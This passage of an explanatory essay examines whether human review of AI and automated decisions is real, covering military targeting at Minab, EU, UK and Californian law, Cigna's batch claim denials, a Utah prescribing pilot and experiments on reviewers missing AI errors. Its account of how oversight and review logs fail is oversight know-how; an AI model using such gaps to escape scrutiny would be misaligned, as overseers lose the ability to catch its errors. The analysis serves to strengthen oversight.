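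It is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about this in March. The Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested and ranked targets for the campaign, but a former senior defence official told the paper that the site was probably already on a list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the bombing who said people were at fault.

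Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who examined the vagueness of "meaningful human control", agrees. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

The Pentagon had also removed some of its own safeguards. A programme launched in 2022 called for staff to map where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the rank at which officers could authorise lethal force. Those decisions reduced human oversight without changing the software.

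#### What Palantir and Anthropic say

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A spokesperson also said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. That may describe its role accurately, but if military staff expected Maven to catch old data and Palantir had never undertaken to do so, they were relying on a check that did not exist.

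Maven ran partly on Anthropic's model Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists. The distinction is small, because an analyst may turn a point of interest into a target with little further work.

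Anthropic declined to comment for the Washington Post's report in March. Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions was apparently true at Minab, but having humans decide did not protect the school.

### Records that would show whether review was real

Investigators could learn much more from records of the review than from the number of strikes. The most obvious record is the time each reviewer spent on each target. Software can log when a reviewer opens a file, enlarges an image and approves a target. A commander may need only a minute to review an airfield that analysts checked the day before. But a log showing 20 seconds per name, with no earlier examination by anyone else, would confirm what the Israeli officers described.

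The log should also record what the reviewer saw. For Minab, an investigator would want to know whether the approving officer's screen showed the date of the latest image, the warning about old data or any trace of the 2019 note. An officer who saw the warning and dismissed it made a different mistake from one who saw only a label and coordinates.

Reviewers' refusals can show how well they catch errors if there is an independent estimate of how many proposals are wrong. If Lavender was wrong about one name in ten, reviewers who caught every error would have rejected about 10 per cent of its names. An override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject) of 1 per cent would mean they missed at least nine in ten of the errors. Without that estimate, a low rate could also mean that the list was good. The record should include the reason for each refusal, because an officer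 may reject a correctly identified target as not worth a missile.

The age of the data is the easiest item to check. Each entry could show when a named analyst last compared it with a current image, and the system could block approval of an expired entry until someone repeated the comparison. It could also record who overrode an expired date and why. Blocking approval would have slowed decisions in the first days of the war, and commanders would probably have wanted an exception for mobile launchers, but an exception seems harder to justify for a building that had stood in the same place for over ten years.

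The US military may not have records of which strikes relied on AI. In February 2024, it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, later tried to find out whether AI had contributed to one of the strikes, which killed a man. A military spokesperson said the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. If that is right, it also cannot compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI.

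Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. The military normally does this check in three stages. According to Cohen's sources, analysts finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike and concluded that the United States was responsible. By early July, commanders had still not ordered the third, a full review of the satellite images and other intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. But the sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interviews from that investigation, so most of the people still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

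## Human review of automated decisions about people

A European bank that lets software refuse loans must follow stricter rules than one whose staff make the final decision. The same goes for a platform that dismisses drivers or an employer that screens job applications. Companies therefore have a reason to have an employee review the software's decisions, and regulators have to work out whether that employee contributes anything. Most of the legal texts require the reviewer to have the power to change the result, but none of them specifies how long a review must take.

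### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects, such as the refusal of credit or a job. Although it is worded like a right that people have to claim, a company can break it even if no customer objects. A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. To use sensitive data in such a decision, such as health records, the company also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

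A person can review a case before or after the decision. If a loan officer properly considers an application before the bank refuses it, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the contract or the applicant's consent allows a computer to decide alone and it refuses the application, the applicant can then ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. In both situations, the Working Party requires the reviewer to have authority and competence.

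Under the guidelines, a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Human involvement counts if an employee treats the software's output as a recommendation and weighs other factors, but not if the employee routinely applies the software's profiles with no real influence on the outcome. Companies should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when they assess a system's risks.

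It is hard to tell from outside how much a human reviewer influences a decision. If a loan officer rarely overrides the software's refusals, the officer may be approving them without scrutiny, or the software may usually be right. The same ambiguity arises when people review military targets.

### When a credit score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

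This left OQ with nobody who could explain the refusal, since a lender generally does not know how the agency calculates a score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The CJEU reasoned that companies could circumvent Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation for someone else's decision.

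After this ruling, a credit agency cannot rely on a bank employee having signed the refusal, because the test is how strongly the refusal depended on the score. That protects applicants from nominal sign-off, but it may also apply to careful lenders, since a diligent loan officer may follow a very accurate score in almost all cases. The court set no percentage for "strongly", so it is unclear how the ruling would apply to a bank that lends to one in five applicants with low scores.

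The court was also concerned with a situation involving an agency, a lender and an applicant. A company that both calculates the score and makes the decision cannot send the applicant back and forth between two organisations. A dispute with such a company is more likely to be about what its own reviewers did.

### Uber's two reviewers

Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam to challenge Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only detected possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam district court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

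In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, reports that Uber's internal protocols told staff to analyse facts beyond the software's output. But Uber did not show how its staff had influenced these decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown its checks to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The judges had no examples or figures showing that the team had spoken to blocked drivers before making a final decision.

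The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing their account. Article 22 does not require an interview, and an interview can be a formality too. But it gives the reviewer information the software did not have, and it leaves evidence that a person took part. A second reviewer who sees the same fraud signal as the first adds no new information and leaves no such evidence.

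The ruling also gives companies an incentive for real review that may hurt the people concerned. The court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision applies only if the decision is solely automated. A driver whose case a person has properly reviewed may therefore learn less about the software than one whose case nobody reviewed. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) objects that software can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the broader reading of the right that the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020. Article 86 of the AI Act has since filled part of the gap by letting people ask for an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision about them.

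In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which had received the drivers' complaints, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority therefore did not have to decide how much review would be enough, and the 2023 ruling remains the better guide to that.

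Uber said it would appeal and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first (quoted in Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Requiring prior review is easy to accept for a permanent removal, which can wait a day. It is harder to accept for a temporary block on a driver suspected of fraud, because the platform may want to act within minutes, although the driver loses income from the first hour.

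### The British and Californian definitions

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not qualify. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

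The British rules also make passing the test less important. A company may generally automate significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. Outside those limits, a company has less to gain from falsely claiming that a person made the decision.

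California's privacy regulations come closest to a checklist. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare, have until January 2027 to comply with the relevant part. The rules apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

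- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

A business that fails this test must notify people before using the technology, explain it on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. It often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

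An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The final version does not, so it differs from the SCHUFA ruling. If a Californian loan officer analyses a credit score together with the rest of the application, the decision falls outside the rules even if the officer relies mostly on the score. However, the officer must analyse the contents of the application, and merely being able to open it is not enough.

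### Article 14 of the AI Act, ability by ability

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to rank job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five things an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

First, the recruiter must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. The recruiter should know if it handles career breaks badly, and should notice if it suddenly starts to reject everyone from one university. Second, the recruiter must remain aware of automation bias. Third, the recruiter must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean a 70 per cent chance of success in the job or a place above 70 per cent of the other applicants, and these call for different decisions.

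The two remaining abilities concern action. The recruiter must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. This last ability matters a great deal for a machine that moves but little for a ranking tool, because an employer can ignore a list.

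Article 14 does not require the recruiter to use these abilities on any given applicant. Under Article 26, the employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer could meet much of this on paper with a well-trained recruiter who never opens an application. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks say little about whether overseers can realistically meet such requirements at each decision point. The effect of the duty to be aware of automation bias is especially uncertain, because knowing about a bias does not necessarily prevent it. For AI agents, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits set in advance can count as oversight under Article 14.

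#### Two people for a face match

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a station's cameras with a watchlist. For these systems, it requires a completed review as well as the ability to carry one out. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

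The word "separately" is important. If each reviewer misses half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter get past both. The benefit could be much smaller if the second reviewer can see that the first approved the match, or if both judge the same blurred image. The rule also has a large exception, because EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

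#### When the duties apply

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as employment, credit, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. Until the high-risk rules apply, people in the EU who want to challenge a merely formal review will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

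The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to make it easier to argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, noted that a draft compromise among the member states no longer included this change. In May 2026 the GDPR part of the reform was still much more contested than the AI part, according to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

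### What the laws have in common

Five conditions recur in these texts and rulings, though no law states all of them.

| Condition | GDPR, with guidelines and Uber ruling | UK Act of 2025 | California | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not stated | Yes, to interpret and use the output | Yes, with training |
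| Access to relevant information | Yes, all relevant data | Not stated | Yes, the output and other relevant information | Mainly about the system and its output |
| Time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though overseers need "support" |
| Actual consideration of the case | Yes, and the company may have to prove it | Implied by "meaningful" | Yes, review and analysis | Only for biometric matches |

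British courts could read the missing conditions into the word "meaningful", as the Working Party did with the GDPR. The AI Act deals mainly with the overseer's abilities and the system's design, and is weaker than the GDPR on whether the overseer considered the person's case. The two laws will often apply to the same decision, so an employer may need both a recruiter who can override the ranking and evidence that the recruiter considered the applicant.

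No law sets a minimum time for review, which is understandable because a reviewer may need seconds to spot a claim with the wrong name on it and an hour to assess a disputed diagnosis. But a very short review can show that other conditions were not met, since nobody can analyse a medical file in one second, whatever their authority and training.

### A doctor who rejects claims in batches

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes PXDX, a review system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether a claimed test or treatment was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it together with many others. A former Cigna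 doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty at a time.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and does not use AI. It also said that the reviews did not deny anyone care because patients had already been treated, but a rejected claim could still leave a patient with the bill.

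Suppose an insurer in Europe did the same. Its doctors would have the authority to pay a claim, the competence to judge it and access to the patient's file. But they would reject claims without opening the files, as the average time would show, so they would not actually be considering them. The decisions would therefore be solely automated under the GDPR, and they would have a legal effect because a refusal to pay affects a patient's rights under a contract. Since the claims reveal diagnoses, the insurer could not rely on the contract alone and would need explicit consent or a suitable law. Requiring a second doctor to click would not help, as Uber found with its two reviewers.

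A British court would probably also find no meaningful involvement, and the stricter rules for sensitive data would apply. In California the doctors would fail the second part of the definition, which requires them to review and analyse the output and other relevant information. But in practice the privacy regulations would probably not apply to Cigna's claims, because California's privacy law exempts most medical information that federal health privacy law protects. A separate state law, in force since 2025, is more useful because it allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and requires them to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

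The AI Act would have the least effect. If the software only compares codes with a list, it may not count as AI under the Act. Even if it does, the Act's high-risk uses include risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but not claims handling by private insurers. An insurer that voluntarily followed Article 14 could give its doctors training and an override button without changing how quickly they reject claims.

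Reviewing 300,000 claims properly, at five minutes each, would take 25,000 hours of doctors' time, which may cost more than it is worth for routine blood tests. An insurer could instead admit that the software decides, explain the rule it applies, and have doctors examine the claims that patients dispute. That would be honest, but it would shift the work to the patients. According to the ProPublica investigation, Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of people to appeal. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would stand without a doctor having read the file. The insurer could find some of the wrong refusals by having doctors examine a random sample and by reopening similar claims whenever they found an error.

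### Reducing review in stages: the Utah pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a trial in which doctors are meant to do less reviewing over time. An AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

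The first reduction in oversight, after 100 patients, removes the chance to stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. A low error count so far would be limited evidence for this change, because 100 patients is a small sample. If the physician found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the physician overlooks half of the errors, it could be as high as about 6 per cent. Rare problems would probably not appear, since a mistake that affects one patient in a thousand has less than a 10 per cent chance of occurring among the first hundred.

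The better justification is that most mistakes with a skin cream are mild and reversible, since a patient whose skin becomes irritated can stop using it. This justification depends on how soon the physician reviews the case, because a review the same evening may come before the patient first applies the cream, while a month later the physician can only record the harm. It is also weaker for acne creams that doctors generally avoid during pregnancy, because the physician may never discover from the record a pregnancy the patient has not mentioned. Someone with acne can usually wait a day for approval, so the reasons for removing that step are cost and access for people who struggle to see a doctor.

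The second step, after 500 patients, needs stronger evidence because reviewers will no longer see most prescriptions. With 500 patients and no errors, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.6 per cent for the error rate. Whether that is good enough depends on how often doctors make mistakes when treating acne, so the trial would need a comparison with ordinary care.

A sample also has to be large enough to reveal a change. If a physician checks twenty prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 5 per cent, the week's sample has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error. If the rate rises to only 1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent. The physician could improve these odds by also checking prescriptions that are more likely to be wrong, such as those for patients who take several other medicines, as long as the random sampling continues.

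Patient numbers alone cannot justify either step. Results from 500 similar teenagers would provide little evidence about whether the system would prescribe correctly for a fifty-year-old with a different skin condition that looks like acne. A sensible rule would make each step depend on the errors found and the range of patients treated, and would bring back advance approval if the error rate rose. It would also restart the count when the company changes the model, because the first 500 prescriptions are evidence about the earlier model.

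## Whether human reviewers catch a system's errors

A doctor who opens every file and has the authority to pay every claim may still approve a wrongful refusal or overturn a correct one. Researchers have measured how often reviewers make such mistakes by giving programmers, doctors, recruiters and bankers AI suggestions to accept or reject. Many reviewers missed a large share of the errors. Some rejected correct outputs so often that their review would make an accurate system's results worse.

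### Review as a detection problem

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyzes oversight using signal detection theory, which psychologists also apply to tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. Suppose a system gets a share *p* of its outputs wrong. The reviewer catches a share *h* of the wrong outputs (the hit rate) and rejects a share *f* of the right ones (the false alarm rate).

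In the simplest case, rejecting a wrong output always corrects it, rejecting a right output always replaces it with a wrong one, and all errors cost the same. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

p · h > (1 − p) · f

The left side is the share of outputs the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share the reviewer spoils. Suppose an insurer's system drafts 10,000 letters and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. A manager catches 60 per cent of the wrong letters and rejects 2 per cent of the right ones.

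| | Manager accepts | Manager rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong letters | 40 stay wrong | 60 become right |
| 9,900 right letters | 9,702 stay right | 198 become wrong |

The insurer now sends out 238 wrong letters instead of 100. The manager judges 98 per cent of the right letters correctly, but there are so many right letters that the 2 per cent misjudged outnumber all the system's errors. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the system gets more than about 3.2 per cent of the letters wrong. A manager who reduced errors with an early version of the system could therefore increase them with a more accurate version while reviewing letters in the same way.

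The result also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, review is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. If it does ten times as much, review reduces the total harm from 1,000 units to 598. Review is probably worthwhile when a pharmacist checks prescriptions for fatal overdoses, because a false alarm may lead only to a phone call to the doctor. Where a false alarm does serious harm, as when a doctor overrules a correct cancer diagnosis, the reviewer needs a much lower false alarm rate.

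Checking also takes reviewers' time. In a test of its model of checking, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) assumes that looking up one figure takes 3 minutes and that missing an error loses 10 hours. On those assumptions, checking every line of a short financial brief saves time only if the error rate is above 4.5 per cent. If the insurer's manager spent 3 minutes on each letter, the 10,000 letters would take 500 hours, and catching 60 errors would save 600. The 198 false alarms would use up the 100-hour difference if each took about half an hour.

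Langer and colleagues distinguish between how well reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) and how readily they object (response bias). Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a manager with the same sensitivity who objected only when very sure might catch 33 of the 100 wrong letters and reject 30 right ones. That would leave 97 errors (67 missed and 30 wrongly rejected), compared with 100 without review. Reviewers who are told to be more suspicious catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs.

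Checking whether a reviewer has caught an error requires a standard for what counts as wrong, which can be hard to find when the question is fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which might fall below the developer's minimum, but an overseer may reasonably disagree that a difference of one person is unfair.

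### Programmers

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, so that a computer can test it. Each participant saw ten short programs with assertions written by a language model. About half of the assertions were wrong.

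The programmers recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 per cent of the wrong ones. At those rates, review reduces errors only if more than about 35 per cent of the assertions are wrong. If 10 in 100 were wrong, review would leave about 29 errors, because the programmers would miss about 5 wrong assertions and reject about 24 correct ones. In practice, review may do less harm than that figure suggests, since a programmer who rejects a correct assertion may lose only a few minutes rechecking it.

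The hardest case was a program that lists the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion looked plausible but failed when an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it recognised that it was wrong. Participants' average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether their judgments were right or wrong. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

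Plain-English explanations did not help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

Programmers seem to know that they miss errors. In a survey of 116 respondents, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that 25.0 per cent thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 44.8 per cent read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and the rest skimmed it or ran it immediately. About 99 per cent had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. These figures are self-reported and do not show how many bugs the respondents caught.

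### Doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

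Doctors given error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those whose recommendations included planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The gap is an average over six cases, only three of which had errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups used it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better without the flawed advice.

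*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals, reports that correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI.

In the best-known older experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

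Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, the median score on diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent for those with access to a language model and 74 per cent for those without it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected correct suggestions, and others may have asked the model narrow questions and never seen its full diagnosis.

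### Recruiters, bankers and officials

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied whether people correct a hiring system that favours one racial group. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online with no hiring experience required. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable.

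Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. They closely followed a moderately biased system, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs in 75 per cent of cases when the system did so in about 74 per cent. When the system recommended only white candidates, participants favoured them 90 per cent of the time. The effect was almost as strong when the system favoured non-white candidates. The recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor.

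The participants had little chance of detecting the bias. The four candidates were equally good, so no single recommendation was clearly wrong, and each participant saw only three sets of recommendations. Discrimination of this kind is visible only in the totals, so an employer has to look for it there and cannot expect a recruiter who reviews one application at a time to find it.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals and told them about the bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well at sums or, in the lending version, had repaid more money.

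About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received grades from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally often. Those deciding alone tended to favour women, while those using the fair system showed no gender preference and those using the generic one favoured men. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants often did not follow either system, however. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although following either system would have earned most of them more money.

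Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and found no automation bias. Participants objected often, but no more often to the discriminatory system than to the fair one. They let through the first system's bias and lost much of the second's benefit. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

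There is less evidence about public officials. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags errors in American food aid payments for staff to correct. The benefit depends on how many of the real errors flagged are corrected, which the simulation assumes to be 80 per cent but does not measure. If staff combined AI flags with ordinary review, 24 jurisdictions would meet the target for payment errors at a 60 per cent correction rate, compared with 27 at 100 per cent.

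Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's 2023 study included 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports a similar result from a medical experiment led by Susanne Gaube, in which wrong advice made readers less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which an employer would not correct just by reminding staff that the advice comes from a machine.

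### Why reviewers miss errors

People find it hard to keep looking for something they hardly ever see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent of the images did, they missed 30 per cent. Wolfe's later experiments suggested that the volunteers saw about as well as before but were more willing to answer that nothing was there.

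That change lowers the false alarm rate as well as the hit rate. A manager who sees one wrong letter in a hundred may reject fewer than 2 per cent of the right ones, and so do less damage than in the example above. But the manager would miss more errors than most experiments suggest, because researchers usually plant many errors in the material they test. About half of the assertions in the programming experiment were wrong, as were half of the recommendations to one group of doctors in Pakistan.

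Time matters too, though these experiments do not show how much. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. The extra time may have helped them find the error, or they may have suspected an error and spent longer confirming it. Wilson and colleagues set a four-minute limit to imitate real recruiters but did not test a longer one. In general, people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check. A busy doctor, for example, has a strong incentive to trust a diagnosis if checking it means repeating the whole examination.

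Seeing the machine's answer first also changes where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave 29 developers small programs with planted defects to review. For some programs, the developers started from a review written by ChatGPT. They kept 89 per cent of the issues it raised and mostly examined the lines it flagged, while developers without it looked in many different places. Those who started from the AI's review found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones. They also saved no time, because they still had to read the AI's comments and check them against the code.

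The last cause, loss of skill, takes longer to appear. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, yet those operators must still step in when something unusual happens. She also noted that even a motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use AI heavily are now losing skills in the same way, because they have fewer occasions to weigh evidence and solve problems themselves.

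The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Before clinics in Poland introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, notes that there is still little evidence on whether such tools improve or weaken doctors' skills over time.

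### When people do improve the results

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

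When people and an AI classified pictures of birds, the people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people only 55 per cent, and together they managed 69 per cent. The people classifying birds knew more than the AI, so they could tell when it was wrong. Those judging reviews were barely better than chance and often overruled the AI when it was right.

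Medicine seems to follow this pattern. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. Human review may therefore become less useful for accuracy as systems improve, unless the reviewer knows something the system does not. For example, an insurance manager who can phone the customer can learn facts that even a very good model lacks.

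The experiments may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also observe that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. These objections apply less to the mammography experiment, whose participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

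Training has had mixed results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants identified an object, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI at a rate of 3.9 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The two groups may have differed before the cadets arrived at West Point, so training may not explain the gap. In Pakistan, 20 hours of instruction did not protect the doctors from planted errors.

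#### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the machine's answer cannot be anchored by that answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent judgments from a person and an AI gives more accurate results than showing the person the AI's advice. At the insurer, the manager would decide from the claim file whether to pay, and the software would then compare that decision with the draft. The letter would go out if the two agreed; otherwise, a second person would examine the file.

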